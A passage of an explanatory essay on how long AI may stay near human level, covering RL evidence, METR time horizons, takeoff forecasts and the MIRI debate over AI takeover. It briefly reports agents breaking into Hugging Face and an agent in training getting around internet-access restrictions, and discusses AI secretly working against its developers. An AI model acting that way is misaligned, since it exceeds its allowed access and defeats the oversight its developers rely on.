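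Partial credit can help even without a teacher. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted puzzles from *Manufactoria*, an old computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed every time, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary RL made no progress.

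The researchers then rewarded the model for each test its program passed. This soon stopped helping, and the model still almost never solved a whole puzzle. But it now succeeded just often enough to learn when they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

This is strong evidence that RL can teach a model a method it couldn't use before, but the new skill was narrow. In a second set of tasks, about simulating bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues also needed a series of tests that gave credit for partly correct programs, and few jobs come with anything similar.

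RL may add more when a model can use tools and respond to the results. Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, repeated the comparison for such agents on tasks that required combining several steps. The RL-trained agent's advantage grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in maths. When Zhai instead trained the agent to imitate solutions from the same data, it could solve fewer of these tasks than before training.

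The conflicting results probably depend on how close each task is to what the model can already do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that controlled everything the model had seen. RL raised success within 128 attempts by up to 42%, but only on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining. It added nothing on tasks that were already familiar or much too hard. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that RL taught models to combine skills in new ways only if they had already learned each skill separately. The length of training may matter too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) finds that RL at first narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but can widen it if training continues long enough. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026),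 also concludes that RL mostly sharpens skills the model already has, but may add new ones at the edge of its ability.

If this is right, each skill a model learns through RL brings slightly harder tasks within reach. The model can therefore improve a lot in fields with many checkable tasks at every level of difficulty, but it stays close to what it learned from human writing in fields without them.

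Developers can prepare a model for this with mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and RL that uses carefully selected data. In the controlled experiments, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks, with the same total compute. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing mid-training data that teaches the basic skills RL will need later, even if those skills don't immediately raise test scores. But someone still has to identify the skills a job requires and find examples of them, and this is much easier for algebra than for management.

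Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and from training runs far smaller than those of the leading companies. AlphaGo Zero started with no skill and surpassed every human player, so RL does not generally limit a system to the skill it starts with. It is unclear how many fields allow practice as good as a game's.

### Could AI research accelerate without other skills?

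Some AI research can be checked automatically. A program can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, but not whether a research direction will produce useful results in two years. Cunningham and colleagues consider what would happen if AI became very good at the research that can be checked this way. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own software, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy.

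The feedback loop described earlier depends only on narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at finding algorithms without becoming a better manager or nurse. How much people outside AI research notice depends on how much software improvements also raise broad capabilities.

The table below gives an invented example. Software efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. In the first year, a doubling of efficiency brings half a doubling in broad capabilities. The last two columns show what happens if that benefit stays the same and if it halves each year.

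| Year | Doublings of software efficiency | Doublings of broad capabilities, constant benefit | Doublings of broad capabilities, benefit halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

In the last column, AI research accelerates dramatically while other skills keep improving at the same steady pace. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit could shrink in this way if broad capabilities need data that better algorithms can't supply. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. AI could then solve old mathematical problems and find new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

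Dividing skills cleanly into those that are easy to check and those that are hard to check is a strong simplification. The easy-to-check skills include much of programming and mathematics, so an acceleration limited to them would still affect many industries. AI research itself may also involve both kinds of skill. AI could become excellent at making existing methods more efficient, where a test takes minutes, but remain poor at inventing new designs, where a test may need a large training run. AI research could then run out of easy improvements before the acceleration had much effect on anything else.

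### Slow feedback, scarce data and physical work

Even with excellent graders and plenty of chips, AI may improve slowly at skills where the outcome of each attempt takes a long time to appear. RL works in rounds, because a model has to learn from one set of attempts before it can make better ones. In the *Manufactoria* experiment, the breakthrough came after roughly 550 rounds, which would have taken a year and a half at one day per round, or 46 years at one month per round. Running more copies of the model gives more attempts per round but doesn't make the results arrive sooner.

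Many important decisions have feedback this slow. A company may need a year to learn whether it hired the right person, and a drug trial can take several years. Developers can shorten the wait with simulations, records of past decisions or early signs of success, but a model trained this way learns to do well on the substitute. People don't get hundreds of rounds of feedback either, yet a manager may become competent after a few dozen hiring decisions. The delay is long mainly because today's training methods need many more examples than people do.

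For other skills, little data exists. Published text contains many finished reports and contracts but few records of how people produced them, such as abandoned drafts, phone calls and the reasons for each change. Companies have some of these records but keep most of them private. Developers can pay experts to create examples, but they have to do this separately for each skill.

Physical work has both problems. People have written trillions of words, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel and do when they repair a pipe or lift a patient. Robots can collect such data only in real time, and they break things while they learn. Simulators are faster but represent friction, soft materials and human behaviour imperfectly. The definition of human level used here covers only cognitive work, so AI could meet it without a robot that works as well as a plumber. But the AI would still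 need to advise plumbers, run laboratory projects and plan building work, which all depend partly on physical experience.

A competent professional has also learned things on the job that no general training could teach, such as which client dislikes surprises and which part of the software breaks whenever someone changes it. Until developers solve continual learning, a model can keep such knowledge only in notes. It may therefore do better than a new employee on the first day but worse than that employee a year later.

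### Mathematics ahead, long projects behind

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't yet released. According to The Next Web, they include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians haven't yet verified the collection.

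When Lean checks a proof, it confirms that the conclusion follows from a formal statement of the problem, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what mathematicians intended and whether the result matters. Still, if even a small share of the manuscripts are correct and new, the model has done work that very few people can do.

Agents did much worse on the research work described earlier. OpenAI's agents needed human help with most of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues couldn't produce an acceptable paper in six days.

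These comparisons involve different models and different standards. OpenAI published its mathematical model's successes without saying how often the model had failed, while experts judged everything the research agents submitted. Still, we'd expect this difference in performance from the way these systems learn. A mathematical problem may be extremely hard, but it is stated precisely, needs nothing from the outside world, and has an answer that a program can check. A six-day project requires fewer brilliant ideas but hundreds of ordinary decisions, and an agent that has chosen the wrong question gets no feedback on the second day to show the mistake.

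### Will the gaps last?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *The shape of AGI* (2023) that AI and people will remain "incomparable" for a long time, even after AI can do most of the tasks in most remote jobs better than the median worker. He thinks this period could last longer than it took to build such an AI.

Barak reasons partly from the claim that capabilities grow with the logarithm of compute. GPT-4 took an estimated 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, and he compares the difference to that between a college student and a high-school student. A somewhat larger model therefore wouldn't jump from novice to superhuman. He also argues that no single number measures general intelligence, or even the ability to do one job. An AI with "50% human performance" is probably better than people at some parts of a job and much worse at others, and more compute will improve its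 performance on those parts at different rates. Even if AI masters each part quite suddenly, its performance at the whole job will rise gradually, because it will master the parts at different times.

His example was GPT-4, which scored above the median student in 20 advanced high-school exams but lost at noughts and crosses without noticing. He expected companies to reorganise work around such strengths and weaknesses instead of simply replacing people. Translation software, for example, had been in use for many years, but human translators still checked its drafts and did most of the high-stakes work.

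Some of this is now out of date. Barak assumed that the compute available for a given budget, including gains from better algorithms, would grow tenfold every five to ten years. If the largest runs grow fourfold and software improves threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute grows tenfold in about 11 months. Ability then rises much faster on the same logarithmic curve. The failure at noughts and crosses is also a poor guide to current models, because GPT-6 Astra, with a suitable harness, completed nearly all of the unfamiliar puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. Barak's point about the mixture of skills has held up better. AI's weaknesses have changed, but in 2026 a model can write a publishable proof and still need help with a day's routine research.

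Barak also gives reasons that have little to do with ability. Voters may refuse to accept an AI as a judge or a mayor however well it reasons, because they want officials who share their values. This could keep people in those jobs for decades, but we couldn't tell from that whether AI was near human level.

*Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that AI's advantage over people may shrink as work becomes more open-ended. Computers beat people at multiplication by an enormous factor and at chess by a smaller one, but they were far behind at software engineering when the piece was written, in the GPT-4 era. This might be because complex problems have so many possibilities that extra intelligence brings little benefit, or because AI was still at an early stage. AI's progress in programming since then favours the second explanation.

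But the same essay also gives a reason why AI might spend very little time near human level in the most complex work. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many levels of planning, so small differences in skill multiply. An AI slightly worse than people at every level would fail badly at such a project, but one slightly better at every level could be far better overall.

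People who expect the gaps to close at around the same time usually point to the possibility of AI doing AI research. Today, a team that wants to improve a model's legal work has to find lawyers, collect examples and build practice tasks, and another team has to do the same for accounting. If AI could do this work, a company could run hundreds of such projects at once. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI systems could help design the practice environments used in RL, which people are only beginning to learn how to build.

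A single discovery might also fix many weaknesses at once. Current models are poor at learning from a few examples in an unfamiliar situation, which may be why they struggle with tasks as different as managing staff, running a laboratory and joining a company. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to improve a benchmark score, discovers an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates its parameters as it works. AI could then catch up quickly in fields where it had lagged for years. An AI that learned as well as people do would also keep its existing advantages in knowledge, speed and mathematics, so it might never be roughly equal to people across all tasks.

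How quickly the gaps close depends on what causes them. Suppose AI is weak in ten fields, and each needs a year of work on data and practice tasks. A company with only enough human researchers for one field at a time would need ten years, while AI researchers could work on all ten at once and finish in a year or less. But if each field also needs five rounds of real projects that last a year each, those rounds will take five years however many researchers the company has. An AI could finish sooner only if it learned more from each round and so needed fewer of them.

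## How long might AI stay near human level overall?

Forecasters call the move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff", and their estimates of how long it would take range from minutes to centuries. They disagree partly about the technology. They also define the start and end of takeoff differently, so one forecaster's takeoff can end where another's begins.

### From Bostrom's three speeds to AI 2027

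In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom measured from human-level general AI to an AI radically smarter than people. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another part of the reading guide to his book, a slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, and reasoned from this equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

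Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how little the AI improves in response to that effort. Bostrom expected this effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success would attract investment and later because the AI would do most of the work itself. He also expected recalcitrance to fall or stay level. For example, a new human-level AI might improve a lot by reading the whole internet, or its owner might buy much more hardware.

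The guide's author doubts this argument, and a commenter on the guide replies that developers would use such easy improvements on the way to human level, leaving few by the time AI got there. That reply has held up well, since developers already use a large part of the internet and some of the world's largest clusters. A takeoff of minutes or days also looks unlikely while applying a new pretraining method takes weeks or months of training.

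Researchers expected a slower change. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey conducted more than a decade ago. It asked researchers to assume that human-level AI existed, and to estimate the chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among highly cited AI researchers, they were 5% and 50%. These answers predate modern language models, so they are weak evidence about the systems companies are building now.

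In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by economic output. He called a takeoff slow if the economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3% annual growth, an economy takes about 23 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than normal growth. He expected a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI should be easier to build, so it should arrive earlier and already have a large effect.

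A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how close the two cases can be. Suppose human output stays at 1, and AI output adds to it and triples every year. Over four years, AI output grows from about 0.01 to 1, so total output doubles from about 1 to 2. In the next year, AI output reaches 3 and the total doubles again, to 4. The four-year doubling comes just before the one-year doubling, and faster growth in AI output would reverse the order. The commenter later raised their estimate of the chance of fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. But output is a poor guide to how long AI would stay near human level, because companies can take years to make use of a new capability.

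Tom Davidson's 2023 model measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, his takeoff starts when AI could do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could do all of it. His central estimate for the takeoff's length is about three years, with a 25% chance of less than one year and a 20% chance of more than ten. The interval from human level to superintelligence begins after that, and Davidson guessed it would last one to 12 months.

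That guess is based on the number of AI researchers a company could run. In one of Davidson's examples, doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 4 million years of researchers' work by the time AI reaches human level. A company with enough chips to train such an AI could then run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of those chips. If the copies shared the work perfectly, they would finish in about two weeks, and Davidson allows about a month.

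Research doesn't divide this neatly, because the copies would have to wait for experiments. Davidson's full model includes such bottlenecks, using a parameter equivalent to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.67. If this value applies to researchers and chips, weighted equally as in the earlier formula, even unlimited AI researchers could only quadruple research effort on fixed hardware. The estimate of one to 12 months therefore depends heavily on how well AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

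Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how fast AI would progress once it had taken over AI research and the software loop had begun to speed up. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years of progress would. They didn't estimate what level of capability that progress would reach.

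In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI goes from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence in about a year. Its authors have since become less confident in such a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures from an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and 60% within three. With his inputs, the model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

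The revised forecast is slower mainly because of research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. Suppose AI has taken over all the research, and only its taste improves. In the earlier model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling took six months, the fifth would take about six weeks in the earlier model and about a year in the new one. The doublings still get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations. The estimate of how quickly taste improves is based partly on how fast AI has crossed the human range in other skills, and that record contains few long or open-ended tasks.

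*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) slowed the forecast again in August 2026 because the forecasting model had ignored the time a company needs to train a new AI after it finds a better algorithm. One author now also gives a 25% chance that other overlooked steps would make it take at least six months to get from an automated coder to an AI as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The update estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. This is evidence about when an automated coder might arrive, but it barely tests the forecast of what would happen afterwards.

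| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level general AI | Radical superintelligence | Probably minutes to years |
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | Human-level AI | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Davidson, 2023, takeoff | AI could do 20% of cognitive work | AI could do all of it | About 3 years |
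| Davidson, 2023, afterwards | AI could do all cognitive work as well as professionals | AI is far better at all of it | 1 to 12 months |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman programmer | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | AI could replace a company's coding staff | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

Lifland's interval could be longer than the time AI spends near human level, because it starts when AI can replace programmers, not most professionals. It also ends only at superintelligence, which AI Futures Project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In chess, a professional has a rating of about 2200 and the human record is 2882, so this standard would require a rating of about 4250. The best program in 2020 was rated 3558, so chess programs still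 fell short of the standard 14 years after one first had a higher rating than any human, even though they beat the best players almost every time.

### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them and getting people to adopt those products. The last two are slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because mistakes in fields such as medicine can do serious harm. They also doubt that AI can do most real-world work much better than trained people. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

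AI has since out-persuaded champion debaters and raised more money than professional canvassers. These results count somewhat against the prediction about persuasion, although donating to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests. In forecasting, the best models still trailed superforecasters in October 2025.

Much of the argument is about adoption rather than capabilities. AI could go from human level to superintelligence inside one company while most others were still learning to use older models. But if AI needs real-world experience to become excellent at management, law or medicine, slow adoption would deprive developers of the feedback they need, and AI might stay near human level in those fields for many years.

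A pilot survey by METR in 2025 found limited support for a sudden acceleration. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. We can't compare these figures directly with Lifland's, because he assumes an automated coder already exists, while the survey respondents also had to consider whether AI would become good enough by 2029.

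### Dividing the gap by the growth rate

If capability depends on effective compute, we can estimate the length of the stay by dividing the distance AI has to cover by its speed. Let G be the factor by which effective compute must grow to take AI from the level of a competent professional to superintelligence. Let c and s be the factors by which training compute and software efficiency grow each year. Since these factors multiply, we add their logarithms:

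years = log₁₀(G) / (log₁₀(c) + log₁₀(s))

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives growth rates of about 4.5× per year for training compute and 3× per year for software, which multiply to about 13.5× per year. If G is 1,000, AI would stay near human level for log(1,000) / log(13.5) years, or about 2.7 years. With software progress alone, it would stay there for log(1,000) / log(3) years, or about 6.3 years.

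The table shows the results for other gaps and growth rates. The 30× rate is hypothetical and represents software progress that AI researchers have greatly accelerated. The 1.9× rate is Forethought's estimate for training runs of a fixed size.

| Compute growth per year | Software growth per year | G = 10 | G = 1,000 | G = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 3× | 0.9 years | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |
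| 4.5× | 30× | 0.5 years | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |
| None | 30× | 0.7 years | 2.0 years | 3.4 years |
| None | 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| None | 1.9× | 3.6 years | 10.8 years | 17.9 years |

If better software were useful only in larger runs, progress would stop once the runs stopped growing. On the other hand, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements add another factor of 3 per year. If these are counted separately and compute growth stays at 4.5×, the 2.7 years would shorten to 1.9.

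Nobody has measured G. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson considered factors from 10 to a billion for the gap between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it, and gave the most weight to values near 10,000. He had little evidence. Differences in brain size between more and less able people suggested a factor below 10. But GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, and that improvement seemed smaller than the one he was trying to estimate.

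We can also estimate G from how long AI took to cross the human range in single skills. In programming contests, AI took 3.6 years to go from about the median competitor to beating the best team. If effective compute grew 13.5-fold per year (4.5 times 3), it grew about 12,000-fold over that time. In persuasion, AI went from the level of ordinary writers to that of champion debaters in about two years, during which effective compute would have grown about 180-fold. These figures are rough, and neither crossing goes far beyond the best people. The two growth factors also differ by a factor of more than 60, so there may not be a single value of G for all cognitive work.

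The formula also assumes steady growth. With a threefold acceleration of the kind METR asked about, a gap of 1,000 would close in less than 11 months. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI doesn't yet contribute enough to its own development to make acceleration self-sustaining. If it began to do so while near human level, the second half of the gap would take less time than the first.

### What time horizons can tell us

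METR's time horizons measure progress more directly than effective compute does, at least for software work. A model's horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its success rates crosses 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Those figures predate a correction that cut recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

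The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days from 2024 onwards. Several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) calculates that at a doubling time of 218 days, AI would take 4.8 years to go from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 to a one-month horizon. At four months per doubling, it would take about 2.7 years.

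An employer would rarely accept an employee who fails half the time, so METR also reports horizons at 80% success. In its original measurements, these were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon takes about nine months to reach the current 50% horizon, and if they double every seven months, it takes 16. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's time near human level at software work starts when it can do week-long tasks half the time and ends when it can do month-long tasks 80% of the time. If the fivefold difference persists, the horizon has to grow about 21-fold during that period, which takes a year and a half at the faster rate and two and a half years at the slower one.

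METR can't yet follow the trend that far. It put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and says values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has few that take people longer than a day or two. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Having three professionals each attempt a month-long task at $100 per hour costs about $50,000, compared with $300 for a one-hour task. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worried in December 2025 that METR would have all but given up measuring horizons by 2027, which would make it hard to tell steady growth from a sudden acceleration.

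It is also unclear which horizon would count as human level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that an AI that can do everything people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon but needn't be arbitrarily capable. If AI ever gets there, its horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years.

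### If compute grows more slowly

The horizon has grown while companies rapidly increased their compute, and it might grow more slowly if they can't keep doing so. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate by how much. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, A. Better software comes from experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

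dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ determines how much extra experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at a rate g, then:

growth rate of the horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and software stays the same. If ε and λ/β are constant, halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. When Whitfill and colleagues let human researchers contribute to software progress as well, halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%.

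They checked whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A value of about 0.45 fitted both families fairly well, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Ho and colleagues' figures imply a larger increase, roughly fourfold. But the evidence for 0.45 comes from only two families, and most of the horizons are estimates based on other benchmarks.

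Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. It is longer because more of the progress towards 80% happens after the slowdown. The delays grow further in a version of the model in which each increase in compute brings less progress than the one before. In that version, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

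These dates already look too late. The horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2027. Even if it doubled every seven months, it would get there in early 2028, around the time the projected slowdown begins. The model also assumes that the horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, which doesn't fit the faster growth since 2024.

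Kokotajlo suggests that the faster growth came from the rapid scale-up of RL, which can't continue at that pace. If he is right, the forecast would still partly hold, because the horizon should grow more slowly again and a compute slowdown around 2028 could still delay longer or more reliable work by years.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not research labour, limits software progress. They say their forecast would no longer apply if AI researchers began to speed up progress without more chips. Their model therefore can't predict whether that will happen. If it doesn't, the model shows that slower compute growth could add several years to the time AI spends near human level.

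### Deliberate delay

The *AI 2027* authors' forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. But in 2026, some companies deliberately paused some of their training for short periods. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the RL training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

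Pauses this short change the overall pace very little. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold per year, a complete stop of two weeks leaves a company with about 10% less effective compute than it would otherwise have had. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work. These pauses also came before AI had reached human level in most fields. A pause at that stage delays human-level AI but doesn't lengthen the time AI then stays near human level.

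Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted to gain "an extra year or two" and proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

The duration formula shows how much growth would have to slow while AI is near human level to keep it there longer. With a gap of 1,000, AI would stay near human level for 2.7 years if effective compute grows 13.5-fold per year, 3.7 years if it grows about 6.6-fold, and 4.7 years if it grows about 4.4-fold. If software continued to improve at 3× per year, developers would have to limit the growth of their training runs to about 2.2× per year to extend the stay by one year, or about 1.5× to extend it by two. These limits would extend the stay more if software progress also depends on larger runs,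 and much less if AI researchers had raised software progress to 30× per year. In that case, even freezing the size of training runs would extend the stay only from 1.4 to 2.0 years.

A company or country that slows down alone gains less time. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites an analysis that puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the leading American ones, but says the real gap is probably larger. By the four-month estimate, if the American companies stopped and their Chinese rivals continued at the same pace, the rivals would reach the current frontier in about four months. They might take longer if they depend on copying American models.

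So far, Amodei's proposal has produced agreement mainly on outside evaluation. Anthropic committed to having evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and agreed on the need to pace development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump said he would never "stifle" AI. As of early October 2026, the companies haven't announced any shared limit on the size of training runs or the pace of development. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

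## What depends on whether it takes months or years?

If AI stayed near human level for several years, people could see what it does, study how it goes wrong and use it to make its successors safer. If it stayed there for only a few months, they would have to rely mostly on what they had already prepared. In 2025, researchers who all take the danger of AI seriously argued about how much this difference matters.

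The argument was about *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. It calls on the world not to build superintelligence until scientists agree that they can do so safely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments take strong action soon.

### Why MIRI expects a short stay

MIRI gives several reasons why AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best scientists. Transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire, and computers can have far more working memory than people. Evolution didn't shape the human brain for science, and the birth canal limited its size. A developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Developers can also redesign an AI quickly because it is software, and each improvement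 may help the AI make the next. MIRI's main historical example is Go, where it says programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

Most of these are reasons to think that AI can go far beyond people, but they are weaker evidence about how soon it will. Fast transistors don't make a model think ten million times as fast as a person, because a large model performs hundreds of billions of operations for each token. Ten times the training compute is equivalent to about 7 to 13 months of recent progress, by the earlier estimates. Go programs could already beat beginners by 1987, nearly three decades before that final year.

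The essay claims that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. The first objection came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who replied on LessWrong that this was false so far for chess, mathematics, programming, essay writing and recognising dogs in pictures. He thought it was roughly true of Go, but only if playing "at all" means beating one of the thousand best professionals.

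A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence exaggerated, but suggested another way to decide when AI can do a task. Suppose a company needs someone to spot dogs in pictures with an error rate below 10%, and a skilled person manages 5%. AlexNet wasn't accurate enough to do this job in 2012. The first program that was, in 2014 or 2015, was also faster and cheaper than a person and never got tired. This is a good account of how quickly an employer might stop needing people for one task. It doesn't show that AI would quickly become superintelligent, because a program can replace people by being cheap without being much better than they are.

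The defender then proposed a milder claim, that within a "handful of years" after AI becomes competitive with professionals, people usually can no longer compete. Greenblatt found this reasonable, but Buck Shlegeris thought it considerably complicated the essay's argument about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people.

### What a few years would be worth

Shlegeris's reason was that superintelligence would then arrive in a very different world from today's. After several years of AI that could do software engineering, AI research and all remote jobs about as well as people, the public would see much more clearly how important AI is. Researchers could study when these systems start to behave dangerously and test remedies on them. The systems could also do a lot of the safety research themselves. They would bring risks too, but Shlegeris expected those to be easier to manage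 than the risks from superintelligence. He still put the chance of AI takeover at about 35%.

One participant judged takeover about a third as likely if people had three years with such systems, but gave no calculation, so this is a personal judgement. The benefit also depends on how likely a three-year period is. Lifland's forecast implies a 40% chance that superintelligence would come more than three years after an automated coder. If the chance of three years near human level were also 40%, and the participant's estimate were right, the overall risk of takeover would be about 27% lower than if such a period were impossible.

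Greenblatt thought that even six months to a year could be very valuable, because AI can do so much work in that time. He imagined a company whose AI systems at least match top human experts in most research fields and reliably try to do what the company wants. If it ran 60,000 copies at 50 times human speed, they would do 3 million years of work per calendar year. If it assigned 20% of them to safety, those 12,000 copies would each do about eight years of work in two months and 25 years in six. Greenblatt stressed that these figures are very uncertain.

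His calculation assumes that the AI systems are trustworthy. He gave about a 60% chance that AI wouldn't secretly work against its developers until some time after it had surpassed the top experts. He guessed about a 35% chance that this would hold, that there would be enough time, and that the AI would do useful safety research.

The copies would also have little compute for experiments, though this would not limit their work on theory. If safety research depends on experiments as heavily as some estimates suggest AI research does, most of those years of labour would be wasted.

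A MIRI staff member who had helped with the essay doubted that the period would go so well. Companies would still have strong incentives to make AI more capable, and the staff member saw no reason to think that AI would help safety research more than other AI research, or that less safety work remained. In Greenblatt's example, the other 48,000 copies are making AI more capable, which shortens the period that the safety researchers are counting on.

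The same staff member thought nobody can predict this period well enough to plan around it. Many of the hopeful scenarios might fail for the same reasons, so having many of them adds little protection. The staff member therefore preferred a moratorium, because it would help in many different situations. On this view, MIRI didn't need to discuss slow and fast versions separately in a short introduction, since its advice would be the same for both.

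Shlegeris replied that an argument should still describe what its author expects to happen, even if two years with human-level AI wouldn't save anyone. Many thoughtful readers disagree with MIRI because they think those years might. If MIRI considers such a period plausible, he argued, it should say so and explain why the period wouldn't be enough.

### Would lessons from weaker systems carry over?

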